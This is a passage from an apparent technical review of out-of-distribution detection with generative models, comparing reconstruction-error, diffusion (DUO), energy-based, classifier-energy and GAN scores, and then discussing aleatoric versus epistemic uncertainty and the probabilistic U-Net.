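Bhumika and colleagues trained each circuit on one class of a data set and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. They report detection rates at a target false-alarm rate of 5% instead of AUROCs. Across five tables of records, the distance detected 72% of unfamiliar batches of ten rows, compared with 28% for the root likelihood and 35% for typicality. For batches of 100, the rates were 99%, 54% and 61%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a general-purpose comparison of two samples, came close, with 68% for batches of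 ten and 98% for batches of 100. For single rows, the distance detected only 4%, which is no better than flagging rows at random.

Larger batches can cause false alarms. The test checks whether a batch came from the circuit's distribution, which never matches ordinary data exactly. With enough data, a batch test detects these errors in the model and flags ordinary batches. With 1,000 rows, the test flagged 18% of ordinary batches, and the root likelihood flagged 45%. On full-resolution handwritten digits, the test flagged 82% of ordinary batches of 1,000.

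### How easy the standard pairs are

Wang and colleagues (2020) asked what it takes to succeed on these benchmarks. They predicted each value in an image from the preceding ones using a linear formula fitted to the ordinary images. They then checked whether the prediction errors were correlated from one row of pixels to the next, which shouldn't happen for ordinary images. The test uses no neural network and doesn't identify what an image shows.

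With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, its AUROC was 0.95 on house numbers and 0.67 on faces. With faces as the ordinary data, it was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on house numbers. Six years later, the continuous flow with Signal in the Noise scored 0.95, 0.67, 0.91 and 0.99 on the same four pairs. The two teams may have prepared their images differently, so the match could be partly luck. Even so, high scores on these pairs are weak evidence that a method detects unfamiliar content, because differences in texture alone can produce them.

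Resizing can create such differences by accident. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector that distinguished CIFAR-10 images from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, apparently because the detector had been responding to blur.

To reduce differences unrelated to what the images show, Wang and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 classes that contain no vehicles and no animals other than insects. Both sets come from the same larger collection of photographs. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.49 for likelihood, 0.57 for the two-sided likelihood test, 0.61 for the compressor correction and 0.58 for the correlation test. The correlation test reached 0.84 when applied to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder.

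On another benchmark, which used artificial images with matched backgrounds, the correlation test no longer consistently beat the others, and plain likelihood did much better than before. The compressor correction failed completely in one case with an autoregressive model, because the unfamiliar images were slightly more complex than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers may do best to build a test for each problem, using what they know about the outliers they expect.

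## Experiments with reconstruction error, energies and GAN scores

Corrected likelihood scores all need a model that can compute a density or a bound on one. Autoencoders, diffusion models, energy-based models and GANs also provide scores that require neither: the error in a reconstructed image, an energy, or a discriminator's output. The training objectives explain how each of these scores could fail, and experiments measure how often they do. In these experiments, several of the best detectors rely on a second network already trained on other images.

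### Reconstruction at many noise levels

An autoencoder needs a bottleneck of the right size to work as a detector. If the bottleneck is too small, the network reconstructs even ordinary images badly, and if it is too large, the network can copy unfamiliar ones. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, avoid choosing a size by using a diffusion model, where the added noise acts as the bottleneck and one trained model covers the whole range of sizes. A little noise leaves most of the image intact, and more noise removes more of it, until nothing is left and the model generates a new image.

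Their method adds noise to an image at 100 different levels, reconstructs the image from each noisy version, and compares each reconstruction with the original using the mean squared error between pixels and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained image classifier computes from the two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. The method then expresses each of the 200 measurements as a number of standard deviations above or below its average on held-out ordinary images. The OOD score is the mean of these numbers.

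The table shows AUROCs for some of the 15 pairs they tested. Density of states estimation, which combines several statistics from a flow, was the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Plain autoencoder | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 noise levels | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
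| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 | 0.546 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | CelebA, flipped vertically | 0.532 | 0.781 | 0.933 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped vertically | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.632 | 0.510 |

The plain autoencoder has the same problem with house numbers as likelihood does. It rebuilds simple pictures easily, whatever they show, so it detects unfamiliar images only when they are more complicated than the ordinary ones. Changing the size of the bottleneck didn't solve this. A larger version of one autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 when the training data were clothing and the unfamiliar data were handwritten digits, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 for house numbers and CIFAR-10.

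Mirror images are a useful check on what the score measures. No method scored above 0.51 on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs or mirrored faces, as expected, because mirroring doesn't make these images unusual. It does make house numbers unusual, and the diffusion method reached 0.616 on those, while no other method scored above 0.53.

Graham and colleagues also trained models on one of six kinds of medical image, such as hand X-rays or head CT scans, and treated the other five as unfamiliar. The diffusion method's AUROC was at least 0.993, while the plain autoencoder's ranged from 0.895 to 0.997. A detector like this could catch a scan sent to the wrong program, but the test gives little evidence of whether it would notice an unusual disease in the right kind of scan.

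The 100 reconstructions take 5,050 passes through the network. Using 25 of them cuts this to 1,225 and lowers the average AUROC by only about 0.006. Even so, the researchers consider the method better suited to medical images, where a warning can take minutes, than to self-driving cars.

### How much depends on the measure of distance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, remove part of the image instead of adding noise to it. They divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid, blank out alternate squares as on a checkerboard, and have a diffusion model fill the gaps. They do this ten times, switching between the two sets of squares, and use the median LPIPS distance between the original and the filled-in versions as the score. A model trained on faces should fill the gaps in a picture of a fire hydrant with something that doesn't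 belong there.

Across twelve pairs of small-image datasets, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.833 for likelihood corrected by compressed file size and 0.651 for a plain autoencoder. A poorly chosen mask can make the score worse than guessing. This happened when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on Japanese characters as the unfamiliar images, because blanking out the centre of the picture removed too much of it.

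The measure of distance matters far more. The next table shows the AUROC for different distance measures when the same diffusion model fills in the same images. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and SimCLRv2 is another pretrained image network.

| Distance between original and filled-in image | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.155 | 0.548 |
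| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 |

Measured pixel by pixel, the diffusion model restores house numbers more accurately than it restores the photographs it was trained on. The detector succeeds on this pair because it uses features from a separate network, and the restored house numbers look wrong in those features. Graham and colleagues found much the same on this pair, where their method had an AUROC of 0.402 with squared error alone and 0.985 with LPIPS alone. LPIPS isn't always better, though. With a model trained on house numbers and tested on faces, the AUROC was 0.997 with squared error and 0.875 with LPIPS, which is why they use both.

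Both papers call their methods unsupervised, and neither method needs labels for the ordinary images. But the result on house numbers is partly due to the pretrained network, just as the success of adding noise in proportion to unfamiliarity was mostly due to an ImageNet classifier.

### Why a perfect denoiser can fail

Better training need not cure the low errors on house numbers. As the two-term split by Javid and colleagues showed, even an ideal denoiser gives OOD images lower errors if they are easy enough to denoise. To write the split in terms of errors, let D_p be the ideal denoiser for ordinary images and D_q the ideal denoiser for the OOD images. Let U_p be the average squared error of D_p on ordinary images, and U_q that of D_q on OOD images. When a detector applies D_p to everything,

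average OOD error − average ordinary error = (U_q − U_p) + E_q‖D_q(y) − D_p(y)‖²,

where y is a noisy OOD image. To derive this, write the error on an OOD image x as (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p). For any given y, the first part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when one squares the sum.

The last term is the mismatch between the two denoisers, and U_q − U_p is the difference in difficulty.

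To test this in practice, Javid and colleagues trained another denoiser on house numbers and estimated each term, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data. House numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the measured gap, so the explanation fits trained networks as well as ideal ones.

The failure can occur even when OOD data lie in a gap between ordinary clusters. Suppose every ordinary input is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and every OOD input is 0. Adding a lot of noise makes the two ordinary values nearly indistinguishable, so the denoiser outputs something in between, which is close to the OOD value.

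| Noise (standard deviation) | Average error, ordinary | Average error, OOD | Average uncertainty, ordinary | Average uncertainty, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty here means the variance of the clean input given the noisy one, assuming that the clean input is ordinary. At the higher noise level, the OOD input has the smaller error but still has slightly higher uncertainty, because −1 and +1 are hardest to tell apart at 0. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two parallel sheets of ordinary data with OOD data halfway between them.

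A detector can calculate this uncertainty from the denoiser. The variance equals the noise variance times the slope of the denoiser's output, by an identity closely related to Tweedie's formula. If a small change in the noisy input causes a large change in the output, quite different clean inputs could plausibly have produced that noisy input.

### DUO's second signal

DUO, which Javid and colleagues published in November 2026, measures this kind of sensitivity inside the network instead of at its output, where later layers may have weakened it. It adds noise to an image, shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how one intermediate layer responds. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance, which measures how much the layer's response varies along the three directions where it varies most.

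DUO then expresses the squared reconstruction error and the sensitivity in standard deviations from their averages on ordinary images, z_R and z_J, and combines them:

score = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J.

For CIFAR-10, γ is 0.206. If an image's reconstruction error is one standard deviation below average and its sensitivity is three standard deviations above, its score is therefore −0.206 + 2.382, or about 2.2. The image looks suspicious even though the model reconstructed it unusually well.

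The layer and the weight have to be chosen without any OOD images. Javid and colleagues use rotated and flipped copies of the ordinary images as stand-ins, and pick the layer that best separates the copies from the originals. This seems sensible for faces and house numbers, but it would probably work less well for satellite or microscope images, which often have no right way up.

The table gives the AUROC for all twelve pairs in the main test. EigenScore, the best earlier method on average, estimates uncertainty at the denoiser's output. The column for 100 noise levels shows the method of Graham and colleagues, which Javid and colleagues ran with fewer network passes.

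| Training data | Unfamiliar data | 100 noise levels | EigenScore | DUO, error only | DUO, sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.888 | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
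| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
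| Average | | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

DUO's average AUROC is 0.059 higher than EigenScore's. Two-thirds of that gain comes from the three pairs in which house numbers are the unfamiliar data. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the hardest kind of test for most detectors, the two methods are practically tied. Each AUROC comes from 500 ordinary and 500 unfamiliar images, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

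Most of the combined score's performance comes from sensitivity, which beats EigenScore by itself. Adding the reconstruction error helps most when the model was trained on house numbers and the unfamiliar images are more complicated. It hurts when the unfamiliar images usually have the lower error, as with CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where sensitivity alone scores 0.899 and the combination scores 0.839.

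The method also did well on larger images. With a model of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it detected animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for the best alternative. With ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it averaged 0.882 on house numbers and textures, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore. It took 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, while EigenScore took 9.5 seconds and the inpainting method took more than three minutes.

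### Where DUO still fails

DUO's worst result was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.544 for separating CIFAR-100 test images from celebrity faces using a model trained on CIFAR-100. A competing method, DiffPath, scored 0.887. The choice of layer explains part of DUO's low score. When Javid and colleagues used some OOD images to choose the layer and noise levels, the AUROC on this pair rose to 0.769. But those images were other celebrity faces, so an engineer who didn't know what OOD inputs to expect could not have made the same choice this way.

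The method had similar trouble outside image detection. Javid and colleagues applied it to recorded movements of simulated robots, using diffusion models that plan such movements. It detected random movements almost perfectly. But when the model had learned from a mixed collection of recordings, the AUROCs for movements of medium skill were between 0.51 and 0.58. These movements resemble part of that collection, so one could argue that they aren't unfamiliar.

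Photographs that differ from the training data in subtler ways remain difficult for detectors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plotted the scores that various existing detectors gave to ImageNet photographs and to several modified or unusually difficult collections of similar photographs. The unfamiliar images scored somewhat higher, but the two groups' scores covered essentially the same range. No threshold could catch most of the unfamiliar images without also flagging many of the ImageNet photographs.

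Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the inpainting method scored 0.992 in the paper that introduced it and 0.821 when Javid and colleagues ran it. Density of states estimation scored 0.964 for Graham and colleagues, 0.802 for Bomatter and colleagues and 0.752 for Javid and colleagues. The underlying models and test sets differed. These gaps are larger than most improvements reported for new methods, so only comparisons within a single paper mean much.

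### Energy models trained on images

The energy of a trained energy-based model takes less compute than reconstruction error, since it needs only one pass through the network. Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch showed in 2019 that short Langevin chains and a store of earlier samples were enough to train such models on CIFAR-10, and they proposed the energy as an OOD score. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the joint energy-based model later that year. For a long time, researchers could train these models only on small or uniform images, so the early results are weak evidence of how well the score works on varied, high-resolution photographs.

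On handwritten digits, still a common test, Zemouri reports AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.984 for the energy model trained jointly with an autoencoder. These are the best values recorded at any point in training, and someone without OOD examples couldn't have known when to stop. Detection also wasn't reliably best at the stages of training that produced the best digits. Zemouri doesn't say which images served as the unfamiliar inputs.

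In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (October 2026), Lee, Gladstone and Du trained an energy model called TEM on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. TEM is a transformer that takes in images compressed by the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It computes energies at three different depths and adds them up, so that one can respond to texture and another to the layout of objects. Its images were better than those of diffusion transformers of similar size without guidance, an add-on that sharpens their samples (a Fréchet distance of 3.82, compared with 8.3 or more for two standard models).

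The detection test used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as ordinary data. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), a collection of textures, and two sets of scenes, Places365 and SUN. TEM's training replaced the class label with a blank one 15% of the time, and the test used the energy for the blank label as the score. For the diffusion models DiT and SiT, the score was the denoising error at one noise level.

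| Unfamiliar data | TEM | DiT | SiT | SiT aligned with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| Places365 | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| SUN | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.717 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.549 |

TEM has the best average, but its score of 0.64 on scenes means it detects them poorly. The models it was compared with were also weak. Limiting every model to a single network pass equalizes compute, but Graham and colleagues had already shown that one noise level can work much worse than a hundred. The comparison doesn't show whether TEM would beat DUO or any other detector that makes fuller use of a diffusion model.

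The last column is a control. During training, TEM learns to match its internal features on real images to those of DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs. TEM's success might therefore come from DINOv2 and not from the energy. To check this, Lee and colleagues included a version of SiT trained with the same kind of alignment. It did no better on average than ordinary SiT, and they conclude that alignment alone doesn't explain TEM's lead.

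This control is reasonable but inconclusive. It shows that DINOv2 doesn't improve the denoising error of a diffusion model, but TEM computes its energy directly from the aligned features, so DINOv2 could help it much more. The most direct test would be to measure the AUROC of a TEM trained without DINOv2, but the paper compares such versions only on image quality, where alignment made a large difference.

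The training loss also affects what TEM's energy measures. To stop the energies from drifting, Lee and colleagues add their squares to the loss, which becomes E + E² for a real image and −E + E² for a sample from the model. If real images have density p at some point and samples have density q, the energy that minimises this part of the loss is

E = (q − p) / (2(p + q)) = 1/2 − p / (p + q).

The last fraction is the output of a GAN's ideal discriminator. Leaving aside the other parts of the loss, TEM's energy is therefore a discriminator's output with the sign reversed, where Langevin sampling produces the fakes instead of a generator. If the samples matched the real images perfectly, the energy would be zero for every ordinary image, common or rare. TEM may well be a useful detector, but its AUROC doesn't measure how well density detects unfamiliar images.

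### Energies from ordinary classifiers

The classifier energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues soon became a standard baseline. The OpenOOD benchmark, which runs many detectors under the same conditions, now tests it more fairly than the early papers could. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) lists the energy score's results next to those of the highest softmax probability.

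OpenOOD separates near-OOD datasets, which resemble the ordinary data, from far-OOD ones such as digits and textures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.876 on the near group and 0.912 on the far group, compared with 0.880 and 0.907 for the softmax score. With CIFAR-100, the energy score's AUROC was higher than the softmax score's by less than 0.01 on the near group and by 0.02 on the far group.

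These differences are small, and at a realistic threshold the energy score can be clearly worse, which the AUROC alone does not show. When the threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the energy score also accepted 61% of the near-OOD images, while the softmax score accepted 48%.

Xu and Yang improve the energy score by changing how the classifier trains. A logit is a sum of terms, each a feature multiplied by a weight, and they noticed that a few large terms often decide the prediction. An unfamiliar image that produces one of these large terms can get a confident label. They cap every term during training, so the classifier has to rely on more features. For CIFAR-10, the cap raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.916 on the near group and from 0.912 to 0.946 on the far group. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, it made no difference on the near group (0.825) and only a small one on the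 far group (0.909 to 0.915).

Xu and Yang repeat the claim that the energy score is provably aligned with the density of the inputs. Their own results suggest a simpler explanation, that the cap changes how easily a stray feature can produce a large logit. The classifier is still trained without any inputs from outside the training classes, and the loss still allows the energy to shift.

Labels appear to help more than generative training. The ordinary classifier of 200 ImageNet classes had an AUROC of 0.908 on textures, compared with 0.687 for TEM. The two tests used different ImageNet classes and different versions of the images, so the gap is only suggestive. The pattern is the same with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. There a classifier's energy scored 0.791 and DUO scored 0.657, again under different protocols. Learning the classes probably helps a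 model separate one kind of object from another.

Adding example outliers to training is optional for the classifier energy score, but can improve it further. Liu, Zhou and colleagues observe that methods trained on representative outliers perform very well as long as later outliers resemble them. Their results should therefore be listed separately from those of methods that saw only ordinary data. Even using OOD images only to choose settings can make a difference, and it raised DUO's average from 0.897 to 0.920.

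### GAN scores

Anomaly detection with GANs began in medical imaging. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN to model the normal anatomy of the retina from cross-sectional optical coherence tomography scans. Their method, AnoGAN, scores each scan by adding a term from the discriminator to the reconstruction error from GAN inversion. It correctly identified scans containing fluid or small bright spots, both of which can be signs of disease.

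AnoGAN is slow because it has to search for a latent code. In 2019 the same group published f-AnoGAN, which replaces the search with an encoder that finds a code in one pass. *Sparse-GAN* (2019) applied another GAN to the same kind of scan. *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) describes f-AnoGAN as widely adopted in medical imaging and uses it as a baseline.

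Photographs of many different things are harder to invert than scans of one organ. In the twelve-pair test by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, AnoGAN had an average AUROC of 0.658, hardly better than the plain autoencoder's 0.651, and failed on the same pairs. It scored 0.120 with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, and 0.967 with the two swapped. A generator that can't reproduce a detailed photograph of a frog will often come closer to a plain picture of a digit, so the mismatch mostly measures how complicated the image is.

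Using the discriminator by itself avoids inversion. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) tried this for a powered ankle brace whose controller should detect movements it wasn't trained on. The researchers had to limit how sharply the discriminator's output could change, update it less often and give it a lower learning rate so that it didn't overpower the generator. Even then, the results depended so much on these settings that the GAN did worse than ensembles, which compare the outputs of several networks. This fits the theory, since a discriminator learns to detect the faults of one particular generator, and those faults change with the settings.

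GANs have largely dropped out of recent comparisons on general photographs. None of the twelve methods that Javid and colleagues compared with DUO is a GAN, and the 2026 comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Xu and Yang don't include one either. Researchers may see little need to test GANs again, because diffusion models now produce good images and a usable reconstruction error. A modern GAN might still do better than AnoGAN did, but these comparisons don't show whether it would.

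### The families side by side

Figures marked with the same letter in the table come from the same test and can be compared. Test A consists of the twelve pairs used by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, and test B of the twelve used by Javid and colleagues. Test C is the ImageNet test of TEM. Test D is OpenOOD with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. Figures with different letters can't be compared, even where the data sets have the same names.

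| Family | What the score measures | Labels, outliers or other help | Cost per input | Recent result (AUROC) | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Error in the rebuilt image | None | One pass | 0.651 (A) | Rebuilds simple unfamiliar images too well |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction | Error after adding noise or blanking out squares | Pretrained network for LPIPS | 350 to 10,000 passes; 3.6 to 191 seconds | Inpainting: 0.907 (A), 0.771 (B); many noise levels: 0.817 (B) | Near guessing on similar classes; depends on the measure of distance |
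| Diffusion model, DUO | Error plus sensitivity of an inner layer | Rotated and flipped ordinary images to choose settings | 197 passes; 0.28 seconds | 0.897 (B) | Varied training data, such as CIFAR-100 against faces |
| Trained energy model, TEM | Energy of the compressed image | Class labels and DINOv2 during training | One pass, after compressing the image | 0.717 (C) | Unfamiliar scenes |
| Classifier energy | Combined size of the logits | Class labels; outliers optional | One pass, shared with the classifier | 0.876 near, 0.912 far (D); with capped contributions 0.916 and 0.946 (D) | Accepts many near-OOD images at a practical threshold |
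| GAN inversion, AnoGAN | Mismatch with the closest generated image, plus a discriminator term | None | Hundreds or thousands of search steps; one pass with f-AnoGAN's encoder | 0.658 (A) | Can't reproduce detailed ordinary images |
| GAN discriminator | Estimated chance that the input is real | None | One pass | Worse than ensembles on an ankle exoskeleton | Depends on the generator and on training settings |

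## Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the model

A prediction can be wrong because the input is unfamiliar, because the right answer is ambiguous, or because the model had too little data to learn the answer. A density over inputs measures only how unfamiliar an input is.

Suppose a program outlines tumours on lung scans, and a hospital sends it a picture of a knee by mistake. A good density model would give the picture a low density. Now suppose the program receives an ordinary lung scan with a spot that some radiologists would call abnormal and others wouldn't. Such scans may be common, so their density p(x) can be high, and p(x) contains no information about what radiologists would decide. Finally, suppose 1% of all scans show a certain kind of scar. A training set of 200 scans would contain about two examples of it, and a set of 200,000 would contain about 2,000. The true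 density of these scans is the same in both cases, but a program trained on the smaller set is much more likely to get them wrong.

### The probabilistic U-Net

A model can represent ambiguity by generating several answers. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) does this for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Many segmentation networks give each pixel its own class probabilities without representing how the pixels vary together. If a patch of fur under a sofa is equally likely to belong to a cat or a dog, every pixel in it gets 50% for each. Drawing each pixel's label separately would then label some of the patch as cat and the rest as dog.

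The probabilistic U-Net combines a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with a variational autoencoder conditioned on the image. A "prior net" takes the image and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a latent code of six numbers. The model draws one code, attaches it to every pixel of the U-Net's last feature map, and passes the result through three small layers that output a segmentation. To produce another segmentation, the model draws another code and reruns only those three layers.

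During training, a "posterior net" receives both the image and one expert's segmentation y, and outputs a distribution over codes that should reproduce it. The loss is

E_q[−log p(y | x, z)] + β KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x)).

With β = 1, the value Kohl and colleagues used, this loss is the negative of an evidence lower bound on log p(y | x). The KL term pulls the prior net's distribution towards the codes for all the experts' segmentations. The model therefore learns a density over segmentations of a given image, but not over images.

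To test whether the segmentations vary in the right way, Kohl and colleagues used the squared generalized energy distance,

D² = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)].

S and S′ are segmentations from the model, Y and Y′ are segmentations from the experts, and d is one minus the overlap of two segmentations (their shared area divided by their combined area). Suppose two experts draw the same outline and two mark nothing. A model that always produces the outline scores 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that produces the outline half the time and marks nothing the other half scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the best possible score.

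The first test used 1,992 lung images, each marked by four radiologists. The second used street scenes in which the researchers randomly renamed five classes, for example changing "car" to "car 2" with probability 6/17. This gave 32 possible versions of each scene, with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The table shows the average D² for different numbers of samples.

| Test | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
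|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans | 0.811 | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| Street scenes | 0.874 | 0.337 | 0.248 | 0.206 |

Part of the improvement is built into the measure, because a single sample can't match all the experts when they disagree. But with 4, 8 or 16 samples, the probabilistic U-Net also beat four alternatives built around the same U-Net: a network with random units switched off (dropout), an ensemble of separately trained networks, a network with several outputs, and a variational autoencoder whose prior ignored the image. On the street scenes, only the probabilistic U-Net came close to producing all 32 versions at the right frequencies. Each member of the ensemble learned only the most likely version.

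Kohl and colleagues also counted how many of 16 samples contained a lesion and used the count to predict whether the radiologists had disagreed about its presence. The probabilistic U-Net's accuracy was 0.736, compared with 0.699 for the ensemble and 0.328 for dropout. If dropout scored so low because it gave every image the same label, giving every image the opposite label would have scored 0.672, and the probabilistic U-Net's advantage would be modest.

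Diffusion models now do better on the same collection of lung scans. *DiffOSeg* (2025) compares a diffusion model with the probabilistic U-Net and two later methods. The diffusion model's energy distance was 0.0915 with ten samples and 0.0745 with 50, while the second-best method's was 0.1461 and 0.1358. These numbers aren't comparable with those from 2018, because researchers prepare the scans differently. Kohl and colleagues extracted 12,870 images from the collection, while *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) uses 15,096. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2025) adds other measures because the energy distance doesn't fully capture both accuracy and diversity.

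### Why varied samples do not reveal ignorance

Suppose one model of a coin has learned from two tosses, a head and a tail, and another has learned from a million heads and a million tails. Both generate heads half the time, so their samples can't show which model had more data.

Likewise, more training scans would help the probabilistic U-Net reproduce the radiologists' disagreements, but wouldn't make its sampled segmentations agree. Its loss doesn't determine what the prior net outputs for a picture of a knee. It might be a narrow distribution, so that all 16 segmentations are nearly identical, or a broad one.

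*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) makes this distinction for a diffusion model that generates molecules. It counts the random noise added during generation as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and estimates epistemic uncertainty separately by applying dropout to the network. The general method for estimating epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models that the training data support about equally well, because the data don't determine the answer where those models disagree.

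### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The usual formula for this comparison measures uncertainty by entropy. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If θ stands for the weights of a randomly chosen model, then

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x).

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction, or predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which serves as the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much knowing the right weights would reduce our uncertainty about the label. With an ensemble, one computes it by subtracting the average entropy from the predictive entropy. The table shows this calculation for two networks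 that classify pictures as cats or dogs.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Predictive entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, so predictive entropy can't be used to distinguish an ambiguous picture from one on which the networks disagree. Li and colleagues found this problem in ImageNet, where some photographs show objects from several classes. These photographs are in-distribution, but classifiers are uncertain about their labels. Scores based on that uncertainty separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

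The second row also shows why one network's entropy is an unreliable warning. Each network is certain, and the problem is visible only when their predictions are compared. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If an ensemble disagrees more about one input than another but has about the same predictive entropy for both, some of its members must be more certain about the input with more disagreement.

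In the third row, the epistemic part is zero because the networks agree, but both would be wrong if the picture were an airplane. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calls the missing part a "systematic gap", the divergence between the ensemble's average prediction and a reference prediction. If a picture really has an even chance of being a cat or a dog, and both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.92 bits.

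Mutual information has other faults. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that it isn't highest under complete ignorance. For example, if the networks' probabilities of "cat" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when half the networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and half give "dog" a probability of 1. The paper also cites a finding that estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data contain real ambiguity. It uses the variance of each class probability instead of mutual information.

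The split can be meaningful under stricter conditions. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that if a predictor's whole distribution over class probabilities is calibrated, the aleatoric part equals the average true ambiguity among the inputs it groups together. Ordinary ensembles lack this guarantee. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the epistemic part can become small as models grow, even when training data are limited.

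### Ensembles of density models

Density models can disagree too. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five copies of each model from different random starting weights and scored inputs by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion,

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)].

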